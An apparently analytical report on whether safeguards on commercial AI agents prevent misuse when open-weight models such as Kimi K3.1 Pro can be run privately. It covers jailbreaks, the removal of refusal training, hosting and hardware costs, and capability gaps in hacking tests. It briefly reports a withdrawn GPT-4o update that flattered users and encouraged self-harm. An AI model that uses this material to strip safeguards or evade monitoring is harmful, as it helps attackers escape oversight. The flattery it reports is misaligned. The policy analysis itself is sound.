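# Do safeguards on commercial AI agents reduce misuse when unprotected open-weight agents are available?

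## Closed agents, open-weight agents and the safeguards each can carry

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act in many steps, for example by browsing the web, running code or operating a computer. Companies such as OpenAI sell closed agents, whose models run only on servers that the developer or its partners control. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of these models, which are the numbers that hold what a model has learned. The companies that sell closed agents work hard to stop misusers, people who deliberately direct an agent to cause harm. How much harm this prevents depends partly on what misusers can do with open-weight models instead.

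Suppose a user asks a commercial coding agent to turn a known flaw in a web server into working attack code. If the agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, it will probably refuse. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra would review code for security problems at launch, but OpenAI had blocked it from writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and planned to allow this later for trusted users. The user, who might be a criminal or the engineer who maintains the server, could consider a downloaded model instead. In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Kimi is a real alternative only if the user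 has what is needed to run it and it doesn't refuse the request too.

### The model and the scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It sends the model the user's goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use one, for example to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record of the session and sends the record back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats this capacity to act on connected systems as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

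Scaffolds are often free. Bengio and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a free agent program, and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open source projects in history. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the model from which it later made K3.1 Pro, it also gave away tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Scaffolds also tend to work with both closed and open-weight models. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives instructions for starting a server that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so software written for one can usually work with the other after a change of settings.

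The user in the example can therefore replace only the model and keep the browser, the command line and the files. The replacement may be weaker, because Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

### What a request meets on a closed agent

Model-level safeguards are protections that developers train into the model itself, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the machines of whoever hosts it. A request to a closed agent passes through both.

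A request to a closed agent has to come from an account, so the company can decide who gets an account and what each one unlocks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme named Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards against misuse before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, roughly one that removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the level above, "Critical", because with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

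The next safeguard is further training after the main run, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. Misusers try to get round this with jailbreaks, prompts worded so that the model complies anyway. In OpenAI's own tests of such prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra declines a broader range of requests that could serve either attack or defence when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. This model-level safeguard relies on system-level information, and a copy of the model on a private server would have no flagged accounts.

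Classifiers are separate programs, usually smaller models, that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. With GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. These can still catch a prompt that gets the model to comply.

Agents make it harder to judge a request on its own, because a misuser can split an attack into steps that each look innocent. Developers can counter this by monitoring activity across one or more sessions. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context from multiple conversations and expanded what its monitors examine for high-risk users. It also looks for abuse after the fact. OpenAI monitors every Astra session that uses tools too, but that system is meant to catch the model taking unauthorised actions.

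If the company decides that a customer is misusing its agent, it can close the account, which works as long as the person cannot easily open another. It can also fix the product. OpenAI has a round-the-clock team that responds to newly found jailbreaks, and a fix on its servers reaches every customer. In extreme cases, the company can withdraw a model. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

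### What is left once the weights are public

| Safeguard | On a closed agent | On a privately run copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access checks | The company chooses its customers and what each may do | Absent |
| Refusal training | Customers can try to talk the model round | Present at first, but the holder can remove it |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Run on the company's servers | The holder can leave them out |
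| Monitoring across a session | The company can see every step | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | The company closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Patches and withdrawal | The company changes the version that everyone uses | Old copies go on working |

All of these safeguards except refusal training need control of access, because they work only when each request passes through a machine that the company runs. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is valuable, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off. Moonshot released the weights described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* under its own licence. A licence can give a developer grounds to sue, but it does not prevent anyone from running the model. A developer also cannot take back a release. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had more than 3 million downloads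 a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing those copies.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, so the one in the example may well turn down the same request. But someone who holds the weights can alter the model until it stops refusing. The user need not know how to do this, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that other people have already altered to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and that research on tamper resistance can at best make this burdensome. Closed models can also be altered, because some companies let customers pay to train a model further on the company's servers. Several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used such services, but the company can inspect the training data and refuse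 the job.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better after publication than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. Bengio and colleagues call filtering the hardest safeguard to remove currently. Casper and colleagues report mixed evidence. One team greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons with a filter that took less than 1% of the computing power of the training run, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Filtering out an entire scientific domain seems to last, but filtering meant to instil a habit such as refusal does not. Filtering looks unlikely to work in the case of the user with the web server, because the knowledge that helps someone attack a server is so close to the knowledge that helps someone protect it. Casper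 and colleagues list that case as an open question.

A developer can also offer a model on its own servers first and watch how people use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Moonshot AI has released models on its servers before publishing the weights, but only shortly before. It unveiled K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It opened K3.1 Pro to customers on 24 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. A week and a half is little time to discover a pattern of misuse, and announcing the date in advance leaves the developer less free to respond to one.

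### Three ways to run an open-weight agent

Downloading a leading model is much easier than running it. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) makes this point about K3.1 Pro, then the top open-weight model on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' agent sessions. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, while a consumer graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes at most. K3.1 Pro is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation, since only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. It does not save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different parts, so all of them have to be ready.

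K3 is the same size. SGLang's *Kimi K3* describes a verified set-up using SGLang, a free program for serving models, on a single server with eight NVIDIA B300 processors. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* documents a successful run on two servers with a total of sixteen H200s, an older NVIDIA processor. With the still older H100, the number rises to 32. Each set-up uses data-centre machines with a total of two to three terabytes of graphics memory.

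Owning such machines is the most private way to run an agent, because no outside company sees the requests or can interrupt them. It requires the hardware and the skill to keep it running. The user who reported running K3 on H200s had to abandon one of the two standard serving programs because of a memory fault. A smaller or older model needs less hardware. Moonshot AI's deployment guide for Kimi K2.6 shows it running on a single H200 server, half the hardware in the K3 report. A well-funded criminal group or a state could manage either setup. A lone misuser can't run the full-size model at home, so the realistic options are a much smaller model or someone else's machines.

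Users can rent the machines instead of buying them. Hyperstack, a company that rents out processors, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour and had it answering requests eleven minutes after launch. That was the spot price, a cheaper rate for capacity that the provider may take back. A full day at that rate costs about $1,500. The customer chooses which version of the model to load and which safeguards, if any, to add, so none of the developer's system-level safeguards apply. The rental company has some control, because it has the customer's payment details and can switch the machines off. But it ordinarily can't see what the customer asks the model to do, so it has little reason to switch them off.

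Most people will use a hosted service, where a company runs the model and charges by the token. Thunder Compute, a hardware vendor, calls this the only option for most teams that want K3. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). The $64 that rents Hyperstack's machines for an hour would buy 6.4 million tokens of output at that price, more than a single agent can write in an hour, although an agent that rereads a long record at every step also incurs input charges. A person with one agent who rents hardware anyway is probably paying for privacy or control of the model. Hosted use is already very large. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, customers put 119.1 trillion tokens through Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, according to People's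 Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). That figure may include models whose weights are not public.

A company that hosts an open-weight model stands between the user and the model, so it can apply every system-level safeguard that a closed agent has. The host can check identities, run classifiers, keep records and ban customers, and it chooses whether to offer the original model or a version that no longer refuses. NVIDIA, for instance, offers K3 on trial under its own terms of service. So an open-weight model is not always unprotected. These safeguards are weaker when there are many hosts, because each sets its own rules and a ban by one does not bind the others. When demand for K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity in July, the company stopped taking new subscribers, and Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights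 would let other organisations host the model and modify it.

The user whom Astra refused therefore has several alternatives that differ greatly in quality. The cheapest and easiest is an account with a company that hosts K3.1 Pro, but the user may be refused again, and the company will have a record that it could act on. To get an agent with no safeguards at all, the user needs an altered model and either a host that doesn't monitor use or enough hardware to run the model without a host.

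## The argument that misusers will switch, and the conditions it needs

The user whom GPT-6 Astra refused might be a criminal who now rents hardware and loads an altered copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If everyone whom OpenAI turns away does this and ends up with equally good attack code, OpenAI's refusals change which model writes the code and have no effect on how many attacks follow. The argument has three premises:

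1. Misusers can obtain an unprotected open-weight agent that is about as able as the closed one.
2. The misusers whom the company blocks move to that agent.
3. They do as much harm with it as they would have done with the closed one.

If all three premises hold exactly, the same amount of harm occurs with or without the safeguard, so the safeguard prevents none. But the premises may hold only in part. If half of the blocked misusers switch to an open-weight agent, and they do no more harm than before, the safeguard prevents at least half of the harm that the blocked misusers would have done. A download page for a strong model supports the first premise but not the other two, which concern what people do after a refusal and how well that works.

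### The choice of baseline

The switching argument is a claim about marginal risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) define absolute risk as the total risk and marginal risk as the difference between a risk and a baseline. They consider marginal risk easier to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, which makes estimates of the total unreliable. But a marginal estimate means little without a stated baseline.

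Suppose one kind of cyberattack would cause $155 million of damage a year if a company sold a new closed agent without safeguards. The other amounts in this table are also hypothetical.

| Baseline | Damage a year at the baseline | Marginal risk of the unprotected closed agent |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | $100 million | $55 million |
| Last year's models only | $130 million | $25 million |
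| Everything available today, including open-weight models | $150 million | $5 million |

The absolute risk is $155 million in every row. The first row shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this kind of baseline and estimates it from historical attack rates, past cases and expert judgement. The value of the company's safeguards today is given by the last row. Even perfect safeguards on the new agent would prevent only $5 million of damage, because the other $150 million would occur anyway.

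Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline without modern AI "pre-AI" and one that includes the most dangerous models already available "post-AI". They found that developers often don't make clear which baseline they are using. The choice can determine the conclusion, since a company could accurately describe the same agent as adding $55 million or $5 million of damage, depending on the baseline.

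A small marginal risk is also easy to dismiss when it is given as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in shark deaths. The $5 million in the last row is about 3% of the baseline. For a kind of attack that already cost $150 billion a year, the same percentage would be $5 billion.

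The post-AI baseline also moves. Once the unprotected agent is on sale, the next company's baseline is $155 million. Ten such launches would add $50 million, though each company could truthfully report that it had added only $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls this "risk creep", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about successive open-weight releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the total may rise without anyone noticing. The last row is therefore right about one safeguard at one moment, but it is a poor guide to what the whole industry should do.

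### A method for judging open releases, turned round

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for working out the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. One of its worked examples, automated vulnerability detection (using software to find security flaws), is close to the case of the user with the web server.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources. In the example, the attackers may be lone hackers, small groups or states.
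2. **Describe the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations layer their defences so that one flaw is not enough. They search their own software, and some pay outsiders to report what they find.
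4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that misusers had successfully automated this work with open models. They accepted that companies can monitor closed models better, but doubted that a company could reliably tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use language models too, for example to extend fuzzing tools or to explain what a suspicious file does.
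6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They rated the marginal risk in this example as low. In their other example, fake sexual images of real people, they rated it as considerable, because people can adapt open image models to depict a specific person and can run many of these models on a laptop. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

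The low rating for vulnerability detection now looks outdated. It depended on the assumption about the balance between attack and defence, which is hard to rely on now that OpenAI has placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The method can still be used with newer facts.

Using the method to judge a closed agent's safeguards changes several of its steps. In the second step, the existing risk now includes everything that misusers can do with open-weight models, which the original method leaves out because it is meant to judge those models. This makes the existing risk larger and leaves less for the safeguard to prevent. The third step has to count the protections that some hosts apply to open-weight models, as well as ordinary computer security.

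The fourth step needs a different kind of evidence. Capability tests help an analyst judge a release because they partly show what people can do with the model that they could not do before. To judge a safeguard, the analyst also has to find out what blocked people do next, which no test of a model can show. Casper and colleagues still say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

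Relaxing a safeguard is also easier to reverse than publishing weights, which a developer cannot recall. A company that sees misuse rise can restore the safeguard the next day, but the attacks in the meantime will still have happened, and the company will notice the rise only if it has kept its monitoring. If a company is going to relax anything, this is a reason to relax refusals before monitoring.

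Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparisons with other baselines, such as releasing the model only through a company's servers. They warn against assuming that such a release is safe, because people can get round its safeguards. That is fair, but it can lead to circular reasoning. The developer of an open-weight model can argue that publication adds little because misusers can already jailbreak closed agents, while the company with the closed agent can argue that its safeguards add little because the open-weight model exists. Both arguments may be correct when made, but each treats the other party's weakness as fixed, and if both parties act on them, misusers end up with two unprotected agents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar problem among competing companies, each of which may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

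### What misusers need to know, pay and give up

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its protections to a competitor's level without adding to misuse. They assume that the two models are equally capable, and they doubt that any of the three conditions holds. The same conditions apply when the two models are a closed agent and an open-weight one.

Misusers can switch only if they know about the alternative. Williams and colleagues question whether they do, because information about what a model can do for a criminal may not be public, and people may choose a famous model when a less famous one would serve them better. Open-weight agents are not obscure, given the growth of OpenClaw and the download figures for gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have tuned some of the altered copies for harmful tasks. But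 a misuser may know that such models exist without knowing which altered copy will do a particular job. A professional will probably find out, while someone who asks a familiar chatbot for help on impulse may never look.

Switching also has to take little money or effort. Williams and colleagues think it usually does, but they single out the move from a closed model to an open one as potentially expensive or difficult. The expense and difficulty depend on what the misuser wants. A hosted account is cheap, but requests may be refused or recorded, while privacy requires either a weaker model or expensive hardware and the skill to run it. For that reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The switching argument is therefore much stronger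 for an organised group than for a lone beginner.

The last condition, which Williams and colleagues call unlikely to hold, is that a misuser gains nothing from using both models together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a misuser who divides a task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that complies can achieve more than with either alone. A misuser who already has an open-weight agent may therefore still want the closed one, so keeping it out of reach can still prevent harm. This is harder, however, because the requests sent to the closed agent may look innocent, so the company has to rely more on monitoring than on refusals.

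The three conditions leave out detection. A misuser who gets past a closed agent's refusals can still lose the account later if the provider detects the misuse, a risk that someone running a private copy of an open-weight agent does not face. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models could arrange some monitoring with the companies that host them, but this would not cover private copies.

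Some misusers avoid closed agents from the start because they fear detection, so refusals by those agents don't affect them. Others use a closed agent because it is better or easier. If a refusal pushes them to a private copy of an open-weight agent, nobody can ban them from it, so they may continue for longer than if they had stayed.

### How much harm a safeguard prevents

These considerations can be put into a simple formula. Let *b* be the share of misuse attempts that the safeguards block. Let *s* be the share of blocked misusers who switch to an open-weight agent, and *r* their success on that agent relative to what they would have achieved on the closed one. Of 1,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed, the safeguards stop 1,000 × *b*. Of these, 1,000 × *b* × *s* × *r* succeed after all on the other agent. Subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by 1,000 gives:

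share of harm prevented = *b* × (1 − *s* × *r*)

Suppose that *b* is 0.8, so the safeguards block 800 of the 1,000 attempts and miss 200.

| *s* | *r* | Blocked misusers who switch | Attacks that succeed after switching | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 640 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 720 | 648 | 152 |
| 1 | 1 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

These values are illustrative, not measured. They show that the full switching argument needs both *s* and *r* to be very close to 1. Even when 90% of blocked misusers switch and do 90% as well, the safeguards prevent about 15% of the harm. That share falls below 10% only if the product of *s* and *r* exceeds 0.875, for example when both are about 94%. But safeguards that block only a fifth of attempts can prevent at most a fifth of the harm, even if nobody switches.

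A misuser can try again after a refusal, so *b* is not the same as the refusal rate measured in a test. If Astra refused 91.5% of attempts and a misuser made ten independent attempts, it would refuse all ten about 41% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close the account before the tenth, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The formula makes several simplifications, some of them very important. It assumes that every attack does the same harm, that each misuser makes one attempt, and that a blocked misuser either switches or gives up. It also leaves out combinations of models and misusers who don't start on the closed agent.

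Skill is one reason. Suppose half the attempts come from professionals, who all switch when blocked and do 80% as well on the open-weight agent. The other half come from amateurs, who never switch and would fail if they did. Half of blocked misusers switch, and *r* averages 0.4 across both groups, as in the first row of the table. But only the professionals switch, so the relevant *r* is 0.8, and the safeguards prevent 480 attacks instead of 640. If a professional's attack also does ten times as much damage as an amateur's, the safeguards prevent only about 22% of the damage.

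Detection could make *r* greater than 1. If a company dropped its refusals but kept its monitoring and bans, a misuser might carry out two attacks on its agent before losing the account, while the same person might carry out three on a private copy. Then *r* is 1.5, and refusing misusers would increase the harm if more than two-thirds of those blocked switched. This would require monitoring that works well and misusers who can easily afford to run a private copy, so it is probably unusual. But it is a reason to prefer safeguards that detect misusers over safeguards that only refuse their requests.

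### Old tasks and new ones

The value of *r* for an open-weight model depends on the task. On a task that closed agents have handled for some time, the closed agent might succeed 90% of the time and the open-weight one 81%, which makes *r* 0.9. On a harder task that only the newest models can manage, the closed agent might succeed 60% of the time and the open-weight one 6%, which makes *r* 0.1. If *b* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.9, the same safeguards prevent about 15% of the harm from the older task and 73% of the harm from the harder one.

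For any fixed task, *r* tends towards 1 as open-weight models improve, because the closed agent cannot succeed more than 100% of the time. A year later, the closed agent might succeed at the harder task 90% of the time and the open-weight one 72%. That would raise *r* to 0.8, and the safeguards would prevent only 22% of the harm from that task.

If closed models keep their lead, however, they will by then have gained other abilities that open-weight models lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, in line with the estimate by Bengio and colleagues. While the lead lasts, *r* can stay low for the newest abilities, even though it rises over time for each individual task. Someone who wants help with fraudulent emails probably gains little from the newest model, since an open-weight one may already be good enough, but the difference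 matters more to someone who wants to break into well-protected systems. The average value of safeguards therefore depends on how much serious misuse needs the newest abilities.

The difficulty of attacking real computers also changes as defenders repair their systems. If defenders use the newest closed agents to find and fix flaws first, an open-weight agent that catches up a year later will face harder targets than the closed agent did. In that case *r* may rise more slowly than benchmark scores suggest, at least against organisations that install the fixes.

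### Do blocked offenders usually switch?

Criminologists have long studied a version of the second premise. When a shop locks up its stock or the police guard a street, offenders may commit their crimes elsewhere or in another way, which criminologists call displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures that make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Displacement appeared in 26% of the more than 570 checks for side effects in these evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell among targets, places or times that the measure did not cover, which is called diffusion of benefits. Thirteen evaluations had enough data to compare the amounts of crime. In these, when crime moved to other places, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction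 the measure had achieved.

Later reviews had similar findings. In 2011, Bowers and colleagues pooled data from 16 evaluations of police work focused on small areas. They found that the benefits were at least as likely to spread to neighbouring areas as crime was to move there.

Switching from one AI model to another most resembles tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by a different method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down Guerette and Bowers's results by type of displacement. Tactical displacement appeared in 11 of 49 checks (22%), the lowest rate of the five types. The Center also gives the example of new identification procedures in Sweden, which resemble an identity check on a commercial agent. These procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud, and there was no evidence that they increased other crimes.

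The 22% is a share of checks, not of offenders, so it does not estimate *s*. Bennett and Wright came closer to *s* when they interviewed burglars for *Burglars on Burglary* (1984). When asked what they would do if something prevented them from committing an offence, 43% said they would look for another opportunity. This figure covers only burglary, and the burglars may not have predicted their own behaviour well.

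The figures from the reviews are also rough. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes them as a general guide, because many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions. It also accepts that the research may undercount displacement, since some offenders move to places or crimes that lack good data, such as internet fraud.

Even so, this is good evidence against assuming that *s* is 1 whenever an alternative exists. Offenders often give up because the next opportunity requires more effort, carries unknown risks or hasn't occurred to them. Some overestimate how far a new measure reaches. Similarly, a person who loses an account with one AI company could assume that every other company is watching too.

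But several of the reasons burglars don't move to other targets apply less to people who use AI agents. Offenders prefer places and methods they know, and they are less likely to move the farther they would have to go. A misuser who already runs a scaffold can point it at another model and keep most of the same method. A burglar who gets past a new lock also doesn't open that lock for everyone else, but, as Tse and colleagues note, one person can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and pass the altered copy on to many users. Switching is therefore likely to become easier over time, and a study of the first few months after a safeguard appears could miss much of it.

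The people also differ. The Center reports that career criminals and offenders who want money are more likely to move than opportunists. Many of the attackers AI companies worry about most are organised and after money, or work for states with their own data centres, so for them *s* may be close to 1. For someone who idly asks a commercial agent to break into an ex-partner's email account, *s* could easily be lower than it was for the burglars.

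It is harder to detect misusers switching models than burglars moving to the next street, where researchers can at least count the burglaries. A misuser who moves to a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no record with any AI company, and the victim of a later attack may be unable to tell which model the attacker used. If OpenAI tightened a safeguard and attempted misuse of Astra fell by half, the company could not tell from its own records whether the missing misusers had given up or switched.

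## Tests of the capability gap between open and closed agents

Misusers who switch are hard to count, but researchers can estimate part of *r*, misusers' success on an open-weight agent relative to a closed one, by giving both agents the same tasks. Most published comparisons test hacking. Some report the gap in scores, and others report the lag between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

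An open model can be only a few months behind the best closed models and still score far below them. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four months earlier. But closed models had improved so much in those four months that GLM-5.2 scored less than half as well as the best of them at building exploits.

### How researchers turn scores into months

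The simplest way to measure the gap is to find an older closed model that scores about the same as the open one and compare their release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On short hacking tasks, its closest match is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, a little over four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it matches only Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, which makes the lag almost seven months.

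Another method is to compare when open and closed models first complete the same task. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, was the first model to complete a simulated corporate attack called "The Last Ones". It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed it in July, in 1 of 10 runs. The lag is about three months, but it depends heavily on luck. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time still has a 40% chance. The method also counts Kimi K3's one success in ten runs the same as Mythos Preview's three.

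A single test may happen to suit one model, so some researchers combine many tests into one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In the version that CAISI describes in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

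*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of many models, then plots capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9, so it solves the same task about 53% of the time.

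Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own combined scale and does not rely on a single pair of models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average delay was four months. This rule favors open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in just 5% of the resampled datasets Epoch uses to represent uncertainty. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average rose to six months.

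Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the lag estimated from the same data can be four, six or eight months, depending on what counts as catching up.

All these lags measure the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched, so they may be a poor guide to how long open developers will need to match today's closed models.

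### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on hacking since 2023. In July 2026, it estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking a website's security or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest typically need an expert with more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude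 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network of about 20 machines in four sections, in which an agent tries to carry out a whole attack. The attack takes 32 steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. A lag of 4 to 7 months therefore applies only to the best open-weight model, and a misuser who chose V4-Pro for a long attack would be further behind.

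AISI gives more weight to the narrow tasks because it has many more of them than ranges. When a run stalls, it also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A misuser could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Claude run, which would help with tasks that V4-Pro solves occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck in the same place. These prices are for a hosted service, not for running a private copy.

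CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar estimate for hacking, rating the model about as capable as Opus 4.6. Across all subjects, including mathematics and science, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

CAISI's scores also show how far closed models had advanced in the meantime. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate results such as crashing the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

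### Kimi K3

The most useful comparison for judging safeguards is a joint test from July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It compares Kimi K3 with the best US closed models of the time on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones".

On the range, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 runs, and the two most capable closed models in 6 and 7. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. K3 achieved this in none of its 41 attempts, and the best closed models in 20 of 41 on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3's overall ExploitBench score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models.

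K3 was still a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 on average. The size of the improvement on ExploitBench is less certain. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, but CAISI's own report, two weeks earlier, gave 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference, which may have arisen because CAISI wrote its own version of the test for the earlier report. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 or 11 points, depending on which score is used. Either lead is much smaller than the 44 points by which K3 trails the closed models.

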